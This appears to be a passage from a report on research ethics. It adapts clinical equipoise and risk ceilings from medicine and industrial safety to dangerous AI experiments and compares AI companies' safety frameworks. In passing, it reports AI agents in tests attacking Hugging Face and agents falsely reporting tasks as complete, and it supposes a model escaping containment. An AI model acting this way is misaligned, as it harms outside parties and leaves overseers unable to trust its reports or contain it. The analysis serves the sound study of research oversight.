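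Heynemann and colleagues describe a proposal along these lines, which Søren Holm, Jonathan Lewis and Rafael Dal-Ré made in 2023 after examining antiviral trials from the pandemic. Holm, Lewis and Dal-Ré use "randomisation risk" to mean the risk of being assigned to a group whose treatment researchers know or suspect to be inferior. Under their proposal, researchers must tell participants about this risk and keep it below the maximum that a person may consent to. Heynemann and colleagues would keep clinical equipoise for ordinary late-stage trials of two treatments. They would introduce other tests where nobody can be confident that equipoise holds, as in a trial that keeps adding new drugs for years while standard care outside it improves.

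### Consent without equipoise

Veatch goes further than these critics and argues that nobody needs to be in equipoise as long as the trial's participants give "adequately informed, free, and unexploited consent".

Like Schafer, Veatch starts from the patient's values. Two courses of chemotherapy might offer the same chance of survival, one with hair loss and the other with nausea. Experts might consider them equally good, but a bald man who hates nausea would prefer the one that causes hair loss. Veatch concludes that only the participant's own evaluation matters, and no longer thinks, as Schafer did, that the participant must be undecided. A person can prefer one treatment and still volunteer, perhaps to help others.

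Veatch's conditions are hard to meet. Many cancer patients confuse taking part in research with receiving personal care, which researchers call the therapeutic misconception. A woman who believes that her doctor chose her drug has not agreed to have it assigned at random. A committee would have to turn away many willing patients to enforce the requirement that they be "adequately informed", and would otherwise approve trials that take advantage of them. Infants and unconscious patients can't consent at all. Veatch is right that experts can't tell a patient how much she should mind losing her hair, but a committee can still reject a trial whose terms are bad for her and which she is likely to misunderstand.

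### Four tests a committee could use

**Component analysis**, which Weijer developed, keeps equipoise but applies it to only part of a study. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps. The committee asks whether each procedure in the study could directly benefit the participant. A procedure that could, such as giving a drug, must satisfy clinical equipoise and be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given what the participant may gain. For a procedure that couldn't, such as an extra blood test, the committee checks that researchers have reduced the risk as far as sound science allows and that the knowledge gained justifies the remaining risk. Weijer (2004) adds a limit for people who cannot consent, such as many patients in intensive care. For them, procedures without direct benefit may carry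 no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, which in research rules means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. Every procedure has to pass, so researchers can't use a drug's possible benefits to justify a dangerous test.

Miller and Brody compare two studies to criticise how component analysis sorts research. In one, researchers keep depressed patients off medication and scan their brains. In the other, a drug trial, patients take a placebo. Patients in both studies go untreated for six weeks and run the same risk of getting worse. Component analysis rules out the placebo trial because it fails equipoise, but could allow the scanning study if the knowledge were valuable enough. Miller and Weijer answer that researchers owe sick people a duty of care. London sympathises with this answer, but points out that the patients in the scanning study are sick too.

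**The net risks test**, by David Wendler and Franklin Miller, drops the sorting. Net risk is the risk an experiment adds for a person beyond any benefit it offers them. The committee first has researchers reduce every risk they can. It then checks whether each procedure's possible benefit to the participant makes up for its risk. If it doesn't, the net risk must be sufficiently low and the procedure's value to society must justify it. Finally, it adds up the net risks and checks that the total isn't excessive. A later version by Annette Rid and Wendler begins with the social value of the whole study and lets the committee consider whether the benefits of one procedure justify the net risk of another.

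The terms "sufficiently low" and "reasonable" leave much to the committee's judgment. Bernabe and colleagues complain that under both tests, members reach a verdict before anyone has properly listed the possible harms or decided how much each one matters. They propose that the researchers or their sponsor list the harms and that committee members give each a numerical weight. The total would not decide the matter, but members who disagreed could see whether they differed about the facts or about, say, how bad a week in hospital is.

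**The integrative approach**, London's own test, is based on equal concern for participants and for the people the research will serve. Researchers must remove every risk that isn't necessary to get information the health system needs. If illness or injury threatens participants' basic interests, they must get care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would consider best for them. People may also accept some risk to those interests for the sake of others, but no more than society allows in similar public service. London suggests paramedics, lifeguards and volunteer firefighters as comparisons.

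In 2000, Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady published a broader set of seven requirements. A study needs social or scientific value, valid methods, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants throughout. Miller and Brody draw on this list for their own alternative to equipoise, that researchers must not exploit participants. Miller and Weijer object that "favourable balance" hides the separate demands to reduce a risk, cap it and justify it.

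### One trial, several verdicts

Suppose 300 adults with a serious kidney disease join a trial comparing a new drug with the standard one, and experts disagree about which is better. After six months, a doctor uses a needle to take a sliver of kidney tissue from each participant, only for research. If one in 300 of these biopsies causes bleeding bad enough for a hospital stay, the researchers should expect about one such injury.

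Fried's doctor could not take part in a trial that includes a biopsy done purely for research, because she may do nothing that would impair her patient's health. Freedman's standard doesn't settle whether the biopsy is allowed. London notes that experts agree such a procedure adds risk without benefit to the patient. If equipoise has to cover everything in the trial, it forbids even an extra blood test, and if it covers only the drugs, some other rule is needed to judge the biopsy.

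The newer tests can all approve the trial, though on different grounds.

| Test | Why the biopsy could pass | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Component analysis | The risk is as low as the science allows and the knowledge is worth it | Patients who can't consent, if 1 in 300 is more than a minor increase over minimal risk |
| Net risks test | The net risk is low and the social value justifies it | Further scans and samples that push the total too high |
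| Integrative approach | The information is necessary and the risk is no greater than in comparable public service | A urine test that would give the same information |
| Seven requirements | The study is valuable, fair and favourable on balance, and participants agree | Recruiting only poor patients because they are easier to persuade |
| Veatch's consent rule | Participants understand and freely agree | Participants who think the biopsy is part of their care |

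The three tests disagree about a trial in which the disease is only an itchy rash that does no lasting damage, the biopsy is of the skin, and half the patients get a placebo although a good cream exists. The net risks test and the integrative approach would probably allow this trial. Under component analysis the placebo seems to fail, because no expert thinks it is as good as the cream. Weijer and Paul Miller have argued that leaving a minor complaint untreated can be competent care, but London replies that doctors do recommend treatment for such complaints. If the patients have the kidney disease instead, six months on placebo should fail all three tests.

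If one biopsy in 30 in the original trial caused a serious bleed, and the new drug looked very promising, Rid and Wendler's version would let the drug's promise count in favour of the biopsy, but component analysis would not. Component analysis seems right in this case. A patient might well think the drug worth the risk of the biopsy, but the researchers chose to combine the two, and they could offer her the drug alone unless the trial needs the biopsy to answer its question.

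### Studies that offer participants no benefit

In a challenge study, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. They normally choose infections that clear up by themselves or that drugs can cure. The volunteers fall ill and get no medical benefit. Dangerous AI experiments are more like challenge studies than drug trials, because the people they put at risk usually don't stand to gain a treatment.

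Equipoise does not justify the risk here. Researchers may be unsure whether the vaccine works, but they know that catching the infection is worse for a volunteer than staying at home. Fried's doctor would have to refuse, though London points out that the same strict rule would stop her from removing a kidney from a living donor, which doctors do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* explains why research is harder to justify than living donation. Almost nobody objects when a healthy adult gives a kidney to a sick sibling. People worry more if the kidney goes to a stranger, and more still as the number of steps between the risk and the benefit grows. A study's results may help future patients only if later studies go well, regulators approve the product and a company decides to make it.

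Under component analysis, every part of a challenge study counts as a procedure without benefit to the participant, so equipoise does not apply. The committee checks only that the risks are as low as possible and that the knowledge gained justifies them. There is no upper limit on risk for competent adults, though in 2007 Miller and Weijer were still considering whether to add one. The lack of a limit is a serious gap, because a big enough discovery could justify almost any risk to a volunteer.

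The net risks test has a limitation. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that any net risk makes a procedure inappropriate in treatment, while a low enough net risk may be acceptable in research. All the medical risk in a challenge study is net risk, so the test's result depends on how much risk the committee will accept.

London's comparison with public service gives the committee a benchmark for acceptable risk. A healthy volunteer has no illness for the researchers to treat until they infect her, so the initial questions are whether the risk is necessary and whether society would let a paramedic or firefighter take a similar one. The limit depends on the stakes, since we let firefighters risk more to save a life than to save a building.

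Miller and Brody accept challenge studies if they have scientific merit, a review board's approval, careful monitoring and informed consent. They use social value mainly as a veto. A worthless study can't justify even a small inconvenience, and even a very valuable one can't justify an otherwise unacceptable risk. This closes the gap in component analysis, but Miller and Brody don't say how much risk is too much. Heynemann and colleagues expect people to disagree about that.

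Veatch holds that a volunteer's free and informed consent is enough. This standard makes challenge studies easy to approve, but it cannot justify experiments that endanger people who never volunteered. The nearest medical rule for those people is Weijer's limit of a minor increase over minimal risk. He wrote it for patients who cannot consent, so applying it to strangers whom nobody has asked would be an adaptation. It would also be a permissive one, because the strangers lack even the committee that looks after an unconscious patient's interests.

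## What changes when the experiment is on an AI system

Equipoise can justify a drug trial only because five other conditions usually hold. Patients who stay out of the trial will get one of the two treatments anyway. Those who join have consented. Nobody has good reason to expect one treatment to be far better than the other. Any harm the trial does falls on the people in it, and the investigators can stop the trial. These conditions hold so often in medicine that it is easy to forget the argument needs them, but most of them do not hold for AI experiments.

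| Premise | Capability elicitation | Autonomous-agent trial | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk would get one of the options anyway | Only if the model is already public | Only where such agents are already in use | No, though a developer may point to rivals |
| They consent | Testers do, outsiders don't | Participants do, bystanders don't | Nobody could ask everyone |
| The options are close in expected value | Not if a dangerous model might get out | Often, in a small trial | Not for the most capable models |
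| Harm stays with the participants | While containment holds | No | No |
| Experimenters can stop | Until the model gets out | Yes, but some harm is permanent | Until someone copies or releases the model |

The first premise holds in London's case of the two confident camps, where patients get A or B with or without a trial, so random assignment adds no danger. It can fail for capability elicitation. Agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, which would not have faced that attack without the tests. The premise does hold for a model that anyone can download, since a criminal can run the same test at home. It also holds partly for agent trials, because people on gym waiting lists may already be competing with strangers' booking agents outside any study.

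A developer can't justify a dangerous training run just by showing that a rival will train a similar model anyway. The world would face the risk from both runs, whereas a patient in a drug trial gets only one of the two drugs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total chance from 1% to 1.99%. The developer would have to show that its own run makes the rival's less likely or less dangerous, which is much harder than showing that the rival exists.

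Consent fails for anyone outside the experiment, and in trials among the public it can be hard even to know whom to ask.

The failure of the third premise matters most. In the trials that Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed, the old and new treatments usually did about equally well, so a patient assigned the worse one usually lost little and had about the same chance of getting the better one. The office shop also put little at risk. But a developer who gives hacking tools to a capable model without safeguards accepts, on other people's behalf, a small chance of a very large loss, while a developer who decides against the test only goes without some information.

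Most drugs can hurt only the people who take them. An AI test can hurt people outside the test if its containment fails, and an agent trial in a real setting has little containment from the start.

An AI experiment looks easier to stop than a drug trial, since a developer can halt a training run and delete the model. But stopping doesn't undo everything. Andon Labs could close its shop tomorrow and would still have the lease, and switching off an agent doesn't restore the files it has deleted. Stopping may also come too late. Drug trials tend to go wrong one patient at a time, so a monitoring committee can see bad results accumulate, whereas the first bad result of an AI experiment may be a disaster that leaves no chance to stop. The people watching may also have false information. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

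### When a seven-to-three split is a reason to refuse

Suppose a committee asks ten experts how likely an experiment is to cause a disaster that kills a million people. Seven answer one in a million and three answer one in a hundred. The average is

(7 × 0.000001 + 3 × 0.01) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

At that risk, the expected toll is about 3,000 deaths. Nearly all of that figure comes from the three pessimists' estimates. If the other seven changed their answers to zero, the average would still be 0.3%.

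Suppose that in a drug trial, seven experts prefer treatment A and three prefer B, and each group thinks its treatment saves two more patients in every hundred. If each expert gets equal weight, the expected loss from giving patients B instead of A is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 lives per hundred. That loss is real but small, and if the three are right, the patients who got B gain. Their dissent is the reason to run the trial, whereas in the AI experiment the three experts' dissent is the reason not to proceed, because if they are right, the experiment would expose a million people to a 1% chance of death. A committee that looked only at how the experts split would treat the two cases alike, and both splits fall within the 80 to 20 limit that Johnson and colleagues recommended.

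The experiment also has benefits, but even if everyone agrees that its result would save 100 lives, it would have to save about 3,000 to break even. Some safety tests might do that, perhaps by exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause a separate disaster, but their proposers would have to argue for it.

The answer also depends heavily on how the committee combines the ten numbers.

| Way of combining the ten answers | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
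|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (averages the powers of ten) | about 1 in 63,000 | about 16 |
| Ordinary average | about 1 in 333 | about 3,000 |

The geometric mean would make sense if all ten experts were estimating the risk in the same way, with errors as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. But experts who fall into two clusters probably have two different views of how the experiment could go wrong. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that the pessimists' view is correct. The chance of disaster is then 30% of 1%, plus almost nothing from the other view, which is about 0.3%, the same as the ordinary average.

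### What experts believe about AI catastrophe

Expert opinion about AI is lopsided in much the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, the researchers gave a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. These are the survey series' latest published figures on the question, unless the 2024 results have appeared since October 2025, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* described them as coming soon.

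The median doesn't show how widely the estimates vary. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered one wording of the question, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority with high estimates pulls the mean to more than three times the median.

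Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. So a committee that consulted ten AI models instead of ten people would see a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass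 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if nobody takes extra precautions. These figures look far gloomier partly because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, which is a much lower bar than the death of a tenth of humanity. They are also averages, so high answers pull them up.

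Researchers may have become more cautious about continuing AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so their wording may explain part of the change.

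Forecasters have already disagreed widely about the danger from AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, partly to see whether they could persuade one another. Grace and colleagues quote its median estimates that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that recruited 22 people because they disagreed about this danger. The concerned group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. That gap is about 170-fold, much narrower than the 10,000-fold gap on the invented panel. With equal weights, the average is still about 10%, and it would barely change if the sceptics divided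 their estimate by a hundred.

A committee can't dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists on their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks, and specialists had given it 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-run risk.

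These figures don't measure the chance that one particular experiment ends in disaster, which must be far smaller for nearly all experiments. A committee therefore has to ask its own panel about the experiment it is considering. It should probably also ask each expert for a range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which single answers leave out.

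### Whether averaging gives alarmists a veto

Averaging gives a lot of power to whoever states the highest number. On a panel of a hundred, one member who answers 50% makes the average at least 0.5%, whatever the other ninety-nine answer. Members lose nothing by stating a high number, so someone who wanted to end AI research altogether could block every experiment this way.

The committee could drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging. That would remove a lone pessimist, but the panel of ten would still average 0.25%, because two of its three pessimists would remain. The committee should hear everyone's reasons first, though, since a lone pessimist may be the only person who noticed that the test computer can reach the internet.

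Asking for reasons is more useful than trimming, because a pessimist who describes a route to disaster gives the experimenters something to fix. If the three pessimists think the model could escape through a server that delivers software updates, the team can disconnect the server and ask them again. If they can't name any route, and their estimate stays the same whatever the team changes, the committee has grounds to give it less weight. The optimists should give reasons too, since one in a million is a very strong claim about a model that nobody has tested.

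The median of the ten experts' estimates, which is one in a million, may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, even if the median may be the best guess for ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament was substantially more accurate than their individual forecasts. But many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. On such a question, a forecast of 1% scores almost as well as a forecast of one in a million, so we can't tell from good scores which of the two was right.

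Part of the complaint still holds, because a sincere minority with good arguments could stop an experiment that most experts consider safe. That seems acceptable when the experiment could kill a million people who never agreed to the risk, especially since the minority blocks only the proposed version and the team can come back with a safer one.

### An adapted test

The following test adapts London's version of equipoise to AI. The adaptation is new here, and no review body has tried it.

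> Informed experts outside the team proposing an experiment must disagree about whether running it would serve those who would bear the harm better than any alternative, including a safer version or a delay.

The requirement that outside experts be "divided" sets a minimum level of support. An experiment passes easily if all of them favour running it and fails if hardly any do. London's "reasonable minority" is a sensible reading of how many must be in favour. The experts have to come from outside because the team has already decided that its experiment is worth doing. They also have to be informed, because otherwise a company could win approval by withholding worrying results.

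Because the test compares an experiment with the best alternative, it can rule one out even when the likely losses are small. Anthropic could have let the AI agent running its office shop pay suppliers directly, but that version would have failed, because having a human approve each purchase was less risky and taught nearly as much about the agent's judgement. The San Francisco shop is a closer call. A simulation would have been safer for the staff but less revealing, and informed outsiders could disagree about which was better, so the trial passes.

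To be approved, OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have had to be better than the same tests with no route to the internet. It is hard to see how the version with a route could have served Hugging Face's interests better. However, experts can compare only the versions that somebody has thought of, so if nobody foresaw the route, they might well have approved the test.

If the adapted test did not specify who would bear the harm, experts could count the developer's profits as a benefit. They can still count benefits to the public, such as the early discovery of a dangerous ability. Experts surveyed by MIT judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. Airline passengers similarly depend on aircraft manufacturers, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those manufacturers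 strong reasons to care about passengers' safety.

The AI system itself might be among those harmed. In the welfare experiment described earlier, the researchers let Anthropic's models move between virtual rooms of letters, one of which held criticism and belittling remarks, and compared the models' choices with their stated preferences. The two often matched, more so in some models than in others. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* leaves open whether this measures welfare, or whether the models have any. It also warns that such measures are more likely to miss welfare that exists than to indicate welfare that doesn't, so finding no sign of distress is only weak evidence that there is none. An AI system can't easily give meaningful consent, and a training run may create the being it puts at risk, which makes it very strange to compare how that being fares with how it would have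 fared otherwise. At present, the uncertainty justifies a ban less clearly than it justifies precautions that take little effort, such as letting models end abusive conversations, which Anthropic has done with some of its models.

An experiment should have to pass this test because it puts people at risk for someone else's benefit if almost no informed outsider thinks it is the best option for them. Volunteers in a challenge study can agree to that, but strangers endangered by an AI experiment have not. A pass should also expire when the model changes, since experts who disagreed about one model may all agree about a more capable successor.

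Besides passing the adapted test, an AI experiment needs a risk ceiling, a fixed limit on the probability or expected size of harm that no expected benefit may override. The panel that split seven to three could pass the experiment, because seven experts might honestly believe that it is the best option for everyone, and the expected toll would still be 3,000 deaths. In a drug trial, patients who get the worse treatment usually lose little, because it is nearly as good as the other. Nothing in the adapted test limits the loss from an AI experiment in that way.

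## How small the risk of disaster must be, and when to believe the estimate

If a committee simply weighs expected harms against expected benefits, it would accept the experiment with 3,000 expected deaths if the experiment were expected to save 3,001 people. Under a risk ceiling of ten expected deaths, the committee would have to reject it even if it were expected to save three million.

Nobody knows whether keeping to the ceiling would really lead to nearly three million more deaths, the figure that makes it look like the worse rule. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks*, point out that researchers can usually describe a study's risks much better than its benefits. The study may fail, or it may succeed and add only a little to what doctors know. Anyone who wants to run an experiment can make more risk seem acceptable by imagining a larger benefit, and the benefits people can imagine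 from AI have almost no upper limit.

Weighing risks against benefits also allows small gains for many people to justify a terrible risk to a few. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, imagine a study that gives each of ten volunteers a 50% chance of dying and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong because it is too dangerous for the ten volunteers, even though they agreed to take part, and it is hard to disagree.

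If a committee also sets a ceiling on risk before anyone proposes an experiment, outsiders can see when it later raises that ceiling. A committee that only weighs risks against benefits can accept a little more risk every year without having to admit it.

### Limits for volunteers

American judges drew up the Nuremberg Code in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Its fifth principle forbids an experiment if researchers have reason beforehand to expect that it will cause "death or disabling injury". Miller and Joffe note that the principle gives no figure. It is unclear from the Code whether a one in a thousand chance of death would be such a reason, or whether the limit would be higher for an experiment that could yield more valuable knowledge.

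The principle makes a possible exception for experiments in which the doctors are also subjects. Its drafters were thinking of Walter Reed, an American army doctor whose team exposed volunteers in Cuba to mosquitoes around 1900 to learn how yellow fever spreads. The disease killed between 10% and 60% of the people who caught it. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and an investigator who had experimented on himself died. AI developers might claim the same exception because a catastrophe would kill them too, but their willingness to share the danger doesn't mean everyone else has consented to it.

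Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply the Nuremberg Code to risks faced by people outside the laboratory. On their reading, researchers must still weigh benefit against risk, and may create a dangerous new virus only if the humanitarian benefit sufficiently offsets the risk to life and no safer method could achieve that benefit.

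According to Segal and Wendler, current research regulations around the world set no limit on the risk that a consenting adult may take, although most review committees reject some studies as too dangerous.

*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) discusses the bioethicist David Resnik's proposal that a healthy volunteer should face no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Resnik would let a committee go slightly over 1% for a study of a pressing public health problem.

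Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find it unclear how Resnik arrived at 1%. The figure is close to an American's 1 in 95 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. But the risk was roughly 1 in 40,000 for a year on British roads in 2019, and it is at most about 1 in 300,000 for a single car ride, so someone who compares research with driving can get almost any limit by choosing the period. Challenge studies stay well below 1%. A review of 276 of them, with more than 15,000 participants, found 24 reports of serious adverse events and none of death or permanent damage.

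Miller and Joffe reject any fixed limit on risk because they see no way to set one in advance that wouldn't be arbitrary. They compare research with living organ donation, in which surgeons accept a 0.03% to 0.5% risk that a healthy donor dies, but they doubt that many studies could justify that much risk, because the benefits of research are less certain. In an emergency such as a deadly flu epidemic, they would consider allowing much more risk than usual.

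Any exact limit on risk is partly arbitrary, but so is a speed limit, and that is a poor reason to have none. Miller and Joffe's argument is about volunteers willing to take the risk. For people who cannot consent, *Including Research Subjects without Decision‐Making Capacity Only as Last Resort* considers an absolute limit on risk that would apply whatever the potential benefit. Third parties to an AI experiment are in much the same position.

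### Limits for people who live near a hazard

Industrial safety regulators have long dealt with risks to people who never volunteered for them. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the levels of risk people should tolerate from such plants. He thought these judgements should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to make them.

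HSE divided risks into three regions, as its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. The highest risks are unacceptable, the lowest are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond nuclear power.

The upper limit on the risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, costs and benefits matter, but a plant's usefulness can't normally justify a risk above the upper limit. Separately, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

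HSE did not write these rules for AI, but its limit on large accidents is easy to extend to larger disasters. Fifty deaths at a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year equal 0.01 expected deaths a year. This report's own extension keeps that figure constant, which gives a maximum yearly probability for disasters with higher death tolls.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Highest permitted chance per year |
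|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 (HSE's own limit) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

The split panel put the chance of a million deaths at 0.3%, which is 300,000 times HSE's limit. That limit covers everything a plant does in a year, so an AI developer would have to keep the combined risk of a year's experiments below it. Otherwise the developer could divide one dangerous project into a thousand parts and get each approved.

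### What AI companies have promised

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked these against 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To state how much risk it accepts, a company has to specify both how severe a harm is and the highest probability of that harm it will accept, and no company had combined the two.

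Some companies had specified how severe a harm would have to be, but not what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either "heightened risk" or "severe harm". A severity threshold does little to limit risk without a probability, because no company can promise that the chance of harm is zero.

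Companies mostly set **capability thresholds**, which use a model's abilities as a proxy for the risk. When a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must add certain safeguards or stop. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is reached when models advance by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

The big advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can check them before anyone gets hurt. But risk depends on more than a model's abilities. A model that writes good malware is much more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only ten employees can, and it becomes more dangerous when criminals find easier ways around its safeguards. Ten of the twelve frameworks had little or nothing on monitoring such outside changes. Many thresholds were also vague, using phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining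 "meaningful".

A capability threshold is a proxy for a level of risk, so if a company hasn't said how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell whether it has put the threshold in the right place. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated level.

Anthropic's framework allowed weaker safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. OpenAI's had a similar clause. With these clauses, the frameworks set no fixed ceiling on risk, since the limit rises whenever a competitor behaves badly.

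Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are based on what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which had also helped write the framework that came third. Companies also have little established practice to copy. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on the subject and say that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

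### Three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the planet. Emil Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later gave the writer Pearl Buck a more alarming account. In her 1959 article, Compton says he would have stopped the tests if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that it was slightly lower.

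In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any calculation would have produced that figure. The analysis by Konopinski and colleagues contains no numerical probability and nothing from which to derive one. It does mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about the number through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

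Three in a million is worthless as an estimate, but it may be a genuine limit on the risk Compton would accept. He apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he presumably thought a risk of that size just about acceptable in wartime. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The estimate is also suspicious because it fell just below the limit, and someone who sets a limit after seeing the estimate can always make sure that it does.

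In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make the kind of calculation Compton described. He defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI, and put it at about 90%. Publishing such a figure would force companies to state the risk explicitly. But it wouldn't limit the risk they could take, so a company could publish 5% and continue. Compton's own figure is also a poor model for a careful calculation.

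### The strangelet reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up in 2000, some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

A panel of physicists reviewed the danger for Brookhaven. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that they considered the catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory. They also thought it was decisive evidence that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From this evidence, they calculated an upper bound on the risk over the collider's planned ten years, which in their revised report ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory,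 used the rate at which stars explode and got a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

Kent multiplied these probability bounds by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths under the CERN bound and up to 60,000 under the Brookhaven panel's weakest bound. He argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad when the expected toll is the same. The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd".

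It isn't absurd, and the physicists' own way of judging the numbers was worse. The Brookhaven panel first wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that claim after Kent objected, then declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The CERN group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

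The Moon's survival puts only an upper bound on the risk, which, as Kent stresses, is not the same as an estimate. The true risk may well be zero. Kent's rule is to ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the bound. If not, the experimenters need another argument besides the bound to reassure us.

Kent also derives a ceiling from British radiation policy, which did not accept a chance of more than about one in a million a year of an event that would kill roughly five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this permits a risk of one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, or far less if future generations count. The 10⁻¹⁵ ceiling is about a thousand times stricter than the last row of the table based on HSE's limit. The two British safety rules lead to such different ceilings because nobody wrote either of them with the end of the world in mind, so somebody has to choose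 a ceiling for catastrophe and defend it.

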